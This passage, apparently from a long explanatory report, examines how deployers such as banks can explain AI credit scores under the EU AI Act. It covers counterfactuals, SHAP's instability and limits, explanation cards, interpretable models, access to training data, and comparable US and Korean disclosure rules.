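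A bank should therefore agree on how it will explain scores before it buys a scoring system. It could insist on a function that reports the main reasons for each score, or on permission to run altered applications and share the results with applicants. US lenders have the same incentive, because they cannot lawfully use a scoring product to refuse people if it leaves the lender unable to state the reasons. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but the joinery firm probably can't do so for its recruitment system, even though the applicants it rejects may have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

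BEUC has asked for official guidelines on Article 86. The amended Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86. The guidelines on Article 13 could still address whether providers must help deployers answer affected persons.

### The pending cases

Two Bulgarian cases referred to the CJEU raise questions about Article 86. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that both were undecided in May 2026, and neither appears to have led to an opinion or ruling since. He thinks neither can succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

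In Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24), a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer argues that Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of his fees. The Sofia District Court asks 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union notice *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). They include whether a consumer may know which algorithm calculated an invoice and what went into it, whether a court may demand the source code, and whether a consumer can be made to pay part of the legal costs when the trader explained the calculation only during the lawsuit.

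Even after 2027, Article 86 would probably not apply to these invoices, because Annex III does not list ordinary phone billing. The CJEU could answer the questions on consumer law without deciding what the new right requires.

The DZI case (C-245/25) is closer to the bank's problem. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, two insurers are in dispute before the same Sofia court, and an expert used software with automated or AI elements to prepare his report. He didn't write the software, but he adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The court asks whether Article 86 requires a full account of the algorithm or whether the expert's verification is enough. It also asks whether it may seek a ruling on provisions that do not apply yet.

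EU Law Radar finds a problem with either answer. If the expert must explain the whole algorithm, proprietary software becomes practically unusable in court, because no vendor will disclose that much. If not, he only has to explain what the software licence lets him see. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers a compromise, an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles without the full algorithm. But Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score itself and claimed the method as its own secret, whereas the expert, like the bank, would have to explain a tool that someone else made.

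## What explanation methods tell a deployer about a score

A provider can attach an explanation function to a scoring model even if nobody can read the model itself. Two common kinds are counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have changed the output, and feature attributions, which show how much each input contributed to the output. Both can work by running the model on altered applications and comparing the results, so they suit a neural network as well as a short formula. Unlike a chatbot's account of its own answer, they need a fixed list of inputs.

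### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method starts from the applicant's own data and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

$$\min_{v}\ \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x_0 + v) \neq c(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the applicant's data, $c$ the decision, $v$ a change to the data and $\|v\|$ the size of that change.

Under the published formula, the applicant with the 17% score would have reached the bank's 15% limit with debts of 43% of her income instead of 50%, or with about 1.4 more years at her employer. Which change is smaller depends on how the method weighs a percentage point of debt against a year of employment. If ten points count as much as one year, the method reports the change in debt, but if one point counts as much as one year, it reports the change in employment. The scoring formula doesn't set this weighting, so the provider has to choose it.

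Practical programs also take shortcuts in the search, so the change they return works but may not be the smallest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call such a change a weak counterfactual and the smallest one a strong counterfactual. A weak counterfactual might be that the applicant cuts her debts to 35% of her income, when 43% would have been enough.

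Even a weak counterfactual is a true statement about one other application. That is enough for the loan officer with the wrongly recorded payment, but an applicant who has to act on the explanation needs more. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000, so she plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would be as good as exactly $14,000. With a complex model, either assumption can be false.

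### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The usual version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of other applicants, the comparison data, and take the average output. This is the baseline.
2. Copy one of the applicant's inputs into every comparison record, run the model again, and note how far the average moves.
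3. Copy in her other inputs one by one, until every record matches hers and the average equals her own score.
4. Do this for every possible order of the inputs, and average the movements that each input caused.

The formula for the share of input $j$ is:

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup j) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that went in before $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ come from the applicant and the rest come from the comparison data. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ precede $j$. The shares always add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline.

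Suppose a model outputs 1, for approval, only if an applicant has both a permanent contract and a clean payment record. One applicant has both. In one set of comparison data, half the people have a permanent contract and half have a clean record, and the two are independent. In a second set, 90% of people have a clean record.

| Inputs copied from the applicant | Average output, 50% have clean records | Average output, 90% have clean records |
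|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Contract | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Payment record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the first set, the contract raises the average by 0.25 if it goes in first and by 0.5 if it goes in second. Its share is the mean of the two, 0.375, and the payment record gets the same. With the second set, the shares are:

$$\Phi_{\text{contract}} = \frac{(0.9 - 0.45) + (1 - 0.5)}{2} = 0.475 \qquad \Phi_{\text{record}} = \frac{(0.5 - 0.45) + (1 - 0.9)}{2} = 0.075$$

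The model and the applicant have not changed, but the payment record now seems to matter far less than the contract. Its share is only 0.075 because a clean record does little to distinguish this applicant from the comparison group. A loan officer who concluded that the record hardly matters would be wrong, because a single missed payment would still turn the approval into a refusal. The officer would need a counterfactual to learn this.

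The Shapley rule does not specify which comparison group to use, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes. The paper compares refused applicants with applicants who passed. Some versions of SHAP instead compare the applicant with a single artificial record. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the choice between zeros, averages and medians for that record can fundamentally change the result, and tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point.

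*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, finds that using the training data or the full dataset for comparison makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. That condition doesn't hold for a lender choosing between all applicants and approved applicants, since approved applicants differ from the rest by design. The choice also changes what the explanation means. A comparison with all applicants shows why this person's risk is above average, while a comparison with approved applicants shows what separates her from people who got the loan. A bank can't interpret a SHAP value without knowing which comparison group the provider used, so that information belongs in the instructions for use.

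An explanation also depends on how the data is coded. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping exact ages into ranges can make age look more or less important to the same person's score.

### When explanations of one score disagree

An exact SHAP calculation for a model with 16 inputs has to assess each input against 32,768 combinations of the other 15. Faster exact methods exist for decision trees, but general-purpose programs usually sample the combinations at random, so the answer can change from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show this with a refused applicant from a German credit dataset. One run attributed the refusal to the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and applicant attributed it to savings, the status of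 the current account and credit history.

How often this happens depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues tested a neural network with samples of 100 comparison records, a size common in SHAP tutorials. On a larger credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. On the German data, the usual top input ranked first in about 96% of runs, so the refused applicant's case is not typical of that dataset. The instability also affected high-confidence scores. Summarising the comparison data in a few representative records gave consistent results across runs, but those results were often further from the ones computed with the full data.

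A provider can avoid sampling by explaining groups of inputs instead of individual ones. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* sorts the inputs into six blocks, so 64 runs of the model per comparison applicant give an exact result, but the reasons are less specific. If the block for revolving credit counts against an applicant, she still doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her credit limit too low.

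Different methods disagree even without random error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. The median agreement was below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods calculate different quantities. According to *GRANITE* (2026), the methods differ mainly in how they treat inputs that work in combination and how they treat correlated inputs.

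When inputs are correlated, two versions of SHAP can explain the same decision differently. Suppose a model approves everyone who owns a home and ignores every other field, including whether the applicant pays property tax. All homeowners pay the tax, and nobody else does. If half of the comparison group own homes, the usual version of SHAP gives an approved applicant's home ownership 0.5 and her property tax 0. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing inputs only from records that match the known ones, gives each of the two fields 0.25 because either one can be inferred from the other.

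Both results are right. The first shows which fields the model uses. An officer with a disputed entry needs this version, because it shows that correcting the property tax field would not change the decision. The second shows what each field reveals about the output. It could suit a bank looking for indirect discrimination, since it can attribute part of the score to gender when the model uses only a stand-in for it. The bank would be wrong to use either version for the other purpose, or to average the two.

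### What one explanation reveals about other applicants

Even if the provider has stated all these choices and calculates everything exactly, the officer may still want to generalise, for instance by expecting that applicants much like this one will get similar scores for similar reasons. Günther, Szabados and colleagues examined when an explanation supports any such conclusion, in a paper first titled *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*.

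Their definition of *informative* is a process of elimination. The officer begins with all the models that the provider might be using, given what she knows, such as all decision trees. She strikes out those that would have given this applicant a different score, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Then she strikes out those that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Finally she draws a random sample $S$ of other applicants and lists the patterns of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if it can shorten that list:

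$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

This is a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it by ruling out anything at all about a small group of very similar applicants. Common methods still fail it when the model could be arbitrarily complex.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, usual version | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of separate curves for each input, built from such trees | It is a tree with a known maximum depth |
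| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | It is a tree with a known maximum depth, or its score changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes the new score |
| Strong counterfactual | None of these | It is any of these |
| Anchor, a rule that gives most applicants who fit it the same decision | A tree of any depth | It is a tree with a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

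The theorems behind the table concern tabular data. They assume exact calculation and inputs that vary continuously and can take any combination of values. They hold even if the provider is honest. Adding more explanations does not help, because any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative.

The proof for SHAP relies on how the method mixes records. A SHAP value depends on the model's overall average and on its outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as an income of €41,250. A deep enough tree can treat those records differently from all others, in slices so thin that a random other applicant never falls into one. The SHAP values then give no information about how the model treats anyone else. A strong counterfactual avoids this problem because it guarantees that no smaller change reverses the decision, so everyone within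 a region around the applicant gets the same decision.

The results are less damaging to a bank than they may sound. The proof for SHAP assumes continuous inputs, so it does not directly cover real loan applications, where thousands of people share the answer "no missed payments". The definition also counts only what the officer can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to later research. They accept that explanations help find faults in a model. Because the definition concerns random other applicants, an exact answer about one altered application does not count towards meeting it, although that is what the officer with the disputed payment wants.

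But the theorems show that the value of an explanation depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. A provider could make its SHAP values informative in this narrow sense by also disclosing that the model is a tree of at most six levels. The values might still not be useful, and Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient".

### Correlated inputs and retrained models

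Many facts on a loan application overlap, such as salary and bonus, or income and the ratio of debt to income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs by importance can have all of three properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when the provider retrains the model.
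- **Complete:** it decides every pair, without ties.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The proof is short. A complete ranking has to rank either salary or bonus higher than the other. If it is stable, it ranks the same one higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

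In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 25 models were trained on 10,000 loan applications. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% got a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. Correlated inputs don't always cause this problem. No unstable pairs were found in data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lending company, because the correlated inputs there differed clearly in importance. A bank therefore can't tell from correlations alone whether its own system has the problem.

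The theorem concerns an input's overall importance across retrained models. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of individual scores are on average at least as unstable, if the randomness of training is independent of the choice of applicant. But neither result makes an explanation false for a bank with one fixed model. If that model relied mainly on salary, salary was the main reason for the score, even though a retrained model might have relied on bonus.

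The bank can't treat the ranking as a fact about borrowers and conclude that salary predicts repayment better than bonus does. It should also expect reasons to change after an update. An applicant with the same finances could get the same score as last year but a different main reason. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that different types of models can make the same predictions but differ in their attributions.

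Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that the average can't separate. This works well for studying a type of model but poorly for answering an applicant, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles people to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to their data, and only one of those models scored the applicant. A provider could instead use the retrained models to find which inputs are interchangeable, then report their combined share in the model the bank uses.

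### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards as a remedy for several of these problems. Each explanation comes with a card that lists the conclusions the explanation supports and includes a warning about those it doesn't. The provider, which has access to the model, has to work these out.

Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the Deutschmark (DM) era. The system refuses an applicant and advises her to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. This is an ordinary counterfactual, but the card adds that the advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she does not open a current account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no current account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal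 and the same advice.

An applicant would be unlikely to guess the condition about the current account, and she might well open one along with the savings account. The card is also useful to the bank, because the boundary at 26.5 years shows that the tree uses age, which the bank may want to check against equality law.

Such a card also passes the informativeness test. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of stability is informative even if the model could be any continuous function, again assuming that every combination of inputs is possible. The region might be too small to be useful, but the card would show its size.

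In the second example, a doctor uses a system that predicts heart disease and explains its predictions with SHAP. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and a chart of many patients shows that SHAP values for age are higher in older patients. The system might still predict a lower risk if this patient were older, the opposite of what the doctor would naturally conclude, because changing his age can also change the SHAP values of his other inputs. In one case, the SHAP values on the chart rose with age while the predicted risk fell.

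To build the card, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to this one, varies the age of each, and records how the prediction changes. The card plots the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the SHAP values. The chart is a fair guide to how age affects the prediction for such patients only if the lines are close together. Günther and colleagues found that, with the same model, the lines were close together for one patient and far apart for another, so a general remark in the instructions for use could not replace the individual cards.

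The loan card gives more assurance than the medical card. Everyone in the same final branch of a decision tree gets the same decision, so the provider can read the loan card's conditions directly from the tree. A neural network has no such branches, and it is much harder to find a region in which its decision is certain to stay the same. The dotted lines on the medical card come from 50 patients, and the change for the next patient could be larger. With either card, the deployer has to trust that the provider got it right.

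Günther and colleagues leave user trials to future work, so nobody yet knows whether people misread explanations less often with a card. The loan card is in plain language, but the medical card has a separate chart for each input, and a busy doctor might ignore it. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that cards for SHAP are more technical and hope for simpler ones.

### Models simple enough to read

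The loan card is easy to produce because the model behind it is a decision tree, and people can read a small enough tree without a card. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build readable models from the start in a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She called post-hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong". She reasoned that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.

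One such type is the additive model, which has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values. The published scoring formula is additive until its last step, which turns the sum into a probability. A missed payment adds 0.8 to the sum for every applicant, whatever her income and whoever the bank compares her with. SHAP also works well on additive models. Günther and colleagues point out that an input's SHAP value is then exactly its own contribution minus its average contribution, and does not depend on the other inputs.

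For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin disputed the usual objection that readable models predict less well. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as Compas, the commercial risk tool. That is only one example, but Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common types on twenty datasets and also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. These findings apply to tables such as loan records. Short formulas are not a realistic substitute for neural networks on images and free text.

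A bank or its provider can measure how much a readable model would cost on the bank's own loans, which can't be inferred from an average over twenty datasets. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants will default. A readable model catches 400 of them and a neural network catches 410, and both wrongly flag the same number of good borrowers. If each default costs €2,000, the network saves the bank €20,000 more than the readable model. The bank can weigh that sum against the cost of explanation tools, extra checks and refusals it can't explain. The Financial Stability Institute's proposal for complex models would in effect require this comparison.

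Correlated inputs are a problem for readable models too. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem is most extreme in the lasso, a method that simplifies a formula by setting many weights to zero. The lasso tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others, and retraining can change which one it keeps. The bank could read each formula perfectly and still find salary in one year's version and bonus in the next.

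Reading a model also requires access to it. The theorem on SHAP covers sums of curves as well as trees. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged and the bank receives only each applicant's SHAP values, it learns nothing certain about the next applicant. The bank could work out every score from the curves themselves, but Article 13 does not expressly entitle it to them.

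## What can be understood without access to the training data

A bank that could read every curve in a scoring model would still not know whose loans had shaped those curves. Suppose the provider keeps the earlier scoring formula secret but lets the bank score made-up applications. The logarithm of the odds of default is a simple sum, with $d$ for debt as a share of income, $m$ for missed payments and $y$ for years with the employer:

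$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1d + w_2m + w_3y$$

Four applications are enough to find the four weights. An application with zero in every field scores 4.7%, which corresponds to a sum of −3, so $w_0$ is −3. An application with one missed payment and zero in every other field scores 10.0%, which corresponds to −2.2, so a missed payment adds 0.8. Two more applications give the weights for debt and employment.

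The bank now has the entire model without having seen any past loans. But training on very different sets of loans can produce the same 0.8, so the bank can't tell from the weights whether the provider used 2,000 loans or two million, how old they were, or whether any of the borrowers had recently moved to the country.

### Who may see the data

Providers usually divide their records into training data, validation data for comparing and adjusting versions of the model, and testing data for a final check. Under the AI Act, access to these data sets depends on who requests it. The table draws on the European Commission's text of Article 13, its *Article 74* page on market surveillance authorities, and its *Annex VII* page on notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems before sale.

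| Who | Access to the data sets | Access to the model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Relevant information about them, in the instructions for use | None expressly | "When appropriate", taking into account the intended purpose |
| Affected person | None under the AI Act; her own data under the GDPR | None | None |
| Market surveillance authority | Full access, remotely where appropriate | Source code | For data: relevant and necessary to its tasks. For code: a reasoned request, a need for the code to assess compliance, and tests based on the provider's data and documents that have run out or fallen short |
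| Notified body | Full access, remotely where appropriate | The trained model and its parameters | For data: as for the authority. For the model: a reasoned request, a need for access to assess compliance, and the failure of all other reasonable means; trade secret law still applies |

The deployer's entitlement depends on a loosely drafted sentence. The instructions must contain "specifications for the input data, or any other relevant information" about the data sets. A provider could treat the "or" as a choice, list the fields that an application must contain, and leave out the training data. But "any other relevant information" more naturally covers whatever the intended purpose makes relevant. Article 13(1) supports this reading because it requires that deployers be able to use the output appropriately, and a bank that lends to newcomers can hardly do that with their scores without knowing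 that the provider had no newcomers in its data.

Authorities can get the data more easily than the code. This makes sense because the Act sets quality requirements for the data sets, and nobody can tell from source code whether the past borrowers in the data were representative. For systems that banks use in their financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. A banking supervisor could therefore demand two million loan records from a software company it does not otherwise supervise.

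A notified body can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, and describing the same data better is not enough. However, providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no notified body sees their data before the system is sold.

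Seeing the provider's data may not be enough for an assessor either. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will sometimes need independent data sets for additional tests. An assessor who tests a system only on the manufacturer's cases will not find out how it performs on patients the manufacturer left out.

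### Which questions need the data

A deployer can answer many of its questions using only the running system or its own records. Others require a description of the training data, and a few require the data itself.

| Access needed | Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The system and the bank's own cases | Would the score fall without the missed payment? | Run the altered application |
| | Does the system use age? | Run many applications, changing only the age |
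| | How often is the system wrong about this bank's borrowers? | Compare past scores with repayments |
| A description of the data | How many past borrowers were newcomers? | A count by length of residence |
| | What counted as a default? | The definition the provider used |
| | Which applicants does SHAP compare this one with? | A description of the comparison data |
| The data themselves | Which past loans raised this score? | Influence methods, which also need the model |
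| | Did the provider record some past loans wrongly? | A check of the records against the original loan files |
| | Did any test cases also appear in the training data? | A comparison of the two data sets |

Running altered applications shows what the system does but not whether it is right. The applicant who had just moved to the country would score 12% every time, and the bank would have to lend to many newcomers before learning how they repay. If the provider disclosed that its past borrowers included no newcomers, the loan officer would immediately have reason to doubt the score.

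The definition of default matters for a similar reason. Suppose the provider counted a loan as a default once a payment was 30 days late, while the bank waits 90 days. A score of 17% then overstates the risk as the bank defines it. The bank would eventually notice that its borrowers default less often than the scores predict, but it might conclude that its customers are unusually reliable and start lending to riskier people. The provider could prevent this mistake by stating its definition of default in one line of the instructions.

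A description of the training data can also reveal conditions that no recent test covers. If all the past loans date from years of low unemployment, neither the provider's error rates nor the bank's own test in another such year can show how accurate the scores will be in a recession.

The bank can rely on some of a provider's statements but cannot check them without the training data. For example, only someone with both the training data and the test cases can check that the provider kept them separate. If they overlap, the stated error rates will probably be too low, because the model was trained on some of the answers.

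### What the bank can learn from its own borrowers

Suppose the bank follows 400 borrowers whom the system scored below its 15% limit. After a year, 40 have defaulted. If the bank counts each default as an error, the error rate is 10%, and the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

The bank therefore knows the rate to within about 3 percentage points, from 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to be useful. If the average score of these borrowers was 6%, the scores were too low for this bank. If the average was 8%, the difference from the observed rate could easily be due to chance.

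Now suppose 40 of the 400 are self-employed, and four of them have defaulted. The rate is again 10%, but the margin is about 9 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{40}} \approx 0.093$$

The true default rate could be from about 1% to 19%. The formula behind that range is rough with only four defaults, and a method better suited to small samples gives a range from 4% to 23%. Even if eight of the 40 self-employed borrowers had defaulted, twice the overall rate, the margin of error would be 12 points, so they might still be no riskier than the bank's other borrowers.

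The bank would need about 384 self-employed borrowers to estimate the model's error rate for that group to within 3 points. If one borrower in ten is self-employed, it would have to make about 3,840 loans and then wait a year, by which time the provider may have updated the model. A provider that had tested the model on 2,000 self-employed borrowers could state the error rate to within 1.3 points on the day of sale. Statistics by group are therefore most valuable to deployers that can't produce their own, as long as the borrowers in the provider's test resemble theirs.

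The test also lacks repayment records for refused applicants, and a larger sample would not supply them. A system that wrongly refused thousands of reliable people could therefore pass with excellent results.

The bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If 30% of them default, and the bank again earns €500 on each loan that is repaid and loses €2,000 on each default, the average result per loan is:

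$$0.7 \times 500 - 0.3 \times 2{,}000 = -250$$

A hundred such loans would cost €25,000 and show the default rate to within about 9 percentage points. EU consumer credit law also restricts such experiments, since lenders may grant credit only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The provider usually doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid either, because its data on past loans comes from lenders that also refused people. A good description of the data would explain how the provider dealt with these missing outcomes.

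Checking refusals is easier where a person reviews each one. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. This comparison, which needed no access to the training data, shows that the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The reviewers may sometimes have been wrong, but this much disagreement is a strong sign that nobody should treat a missing AI approval as a refusal.

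### Tracing a score to past loans

The most direct way to find out how a past loan affected a score is to remove the loan, retrain the model and score the applicant again. With 100,000 past loans, the provider would have to train 100,000 models. In 2017 the computer scientists Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed how to estimate the results without retraining, using a technique from statistics called influence functions:

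$$\Delta f_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the change in applicant $x$'s score if the provider had left loan $z_i$ out of the $n$ past loans used in training. $\nabla \ell(z_i)$ measures how strongly that loan pulled on each weight during training. $H^{-1}$ reflects how far the weights would move without that pull, given all the other loans, and $\nabla f(x)$ is the effect of each weight on this applicant's score.

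Koh and Liang tried the method on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Their roughly 20,000 records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then wrongly predicted that many other children would return. When Koh and Liang traced one of these predictions, they found that each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

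A count of patients by age would have exposed the same fault. A hospital that read in a description of the data that it included four patients under the age of ten would know not to trust predictions about children. Tracing is more useful when nobody suspects a problem with a particular group, or when the fault lies in individual records, such as repaid loans recorded as defaults.

The formula assumes that training has found the single best setting of the weights, which is reasonable for a short scoring formula but not for a neural network. *MAGIC*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, reports that for large networks, the estimates of existing methods often correlated only weakly with the real effects of removing data. Their method works back through the steps of the training run and comes close to the best possible estimate. It needs the details of that run as well as the data,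 and repeating the work for every output would take a lot of computation.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a training text of more than 160 billion tokens, or word fragments, for the passages that influenced a model with eight billion parameters. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. This was because some influential passages only made a certain kind of answer or a common name more likely. A passage that supports an answer therefore did not necessarily lead the model to give it.

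A list of influential past loans would be an odd reason to give for a loan decision. In a model trained on 100,000 loans, each one normally changes the score very little, and the applicant can do nothing about other people's debts. Identifying influential loans is better suited to finding faults. It requires the data, the model and the training method, so the provider is the obvious party to do it. The provider could then give the bank a summary without handing over any records, for example that most of the loans that raised this score went to borrowers under 25.

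### US and Korean rules on describing the data

The US went further than the EU in giving professional users a description of training data, but it is about to withdraw the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, and its known risks. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their software developers for these attributes.

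A later proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for these AI "model cards" in another. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model card requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and most of it takes effect on 28 December. The source attributes remain mandatory until then.

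When ONC proposed the rule, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

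Clinicians rarely opened the cards, which is a good reason to stop displaying them at the bedside but not to stop producing them. A large majority of the public comments on this point opposed the removal, and some commenters explained that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. A hospital decides once whether a sepsis alert suits its patients, and its clinicians then see the alert thousands of times. The people making that decision need to know which patients the developer had data on, even if clinicians never look it up.

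The FDA will fill only part of the gap, because many decision-support tools fall outside its device rules. Some are exempt because a professional can review the basis for their recommendations, but their developers still have a reason to describe their data, since the FDA's guidance recommends it. Otherwise, hospitals will have to demand the information in their purchase contracts. That favours large hospitals, just as the lack of a clear EU duty to supply reasons favours large banks.

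South Korea has moved in the opposite direction. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, by Choi, Ko and colleagues, describes the Act as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, operators of "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as health care and hiring, must provide a "meaningful explanation" of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, along with a summary of the training data.

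The Act's wording is somewhat weaker than that summary. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, operators must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the results, the main criteria and an overview of the training data, as far as is technically feasible. Anguk Law Offices, a Seoul firm, stresses that limit. The limit makes sense for the reasons behind a neural network's output, which the operator may be unable to extract. It is much less convincing for the overview of the data, since a company that trained a model knows what data it used, though a company that built its product on someone else's model may not.

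Korea's rule has no equivalent of the EU's "when appropriate", so the operator of a high-impact system can't decide that its customers don't need to know about the data. But an overview can be as general as "Consumer loans granted in Korea between 2015 and 2024", and a bank reading that would not know whether the borrowers included newcomers. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a draft of the implementing decree would require operators to post the key points of their explanation standards and methods on their websites. The key points would then be easy to find, but a text for the general public is unlikely to contain the counts by group that a bank's model experts would want.

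### The arguments over disclosure

None of these rules gives users the training records, and providers have good reasons to resist sharing them. One reason is commercial, since a provider may have spent years collecting loan records from dozens of lenders, and a customer with a copy could train a rival system.

This argument is much weaker against disclosing a description of the training data. A competitor gains little from learning that 3,000 of two million past borrowers had lived in the country for less than a year, though a list of the lenders that supplied the records could be more sensitive. The provider of a high-risk system must already write most of the description. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires for authorities includes, where relevant, datasheets on the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and on how the provider selected, labelled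 and cleaned them. Copying the relevant parts into the instructions for use would take little work. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content.

Loan records describe real people, and removing names does not make the records anonymous, because an exact income, a postcode and a date of employment may together fit only one person. Because those people gave their data to get their own loans, a provider would need a separate legal basis under the GDPR to pass the records to every bank that buys its system. Influence methods create the same problem on a smaller scale, since a report listing the past loans that raised an applicant's score could reveal a stranger's default.

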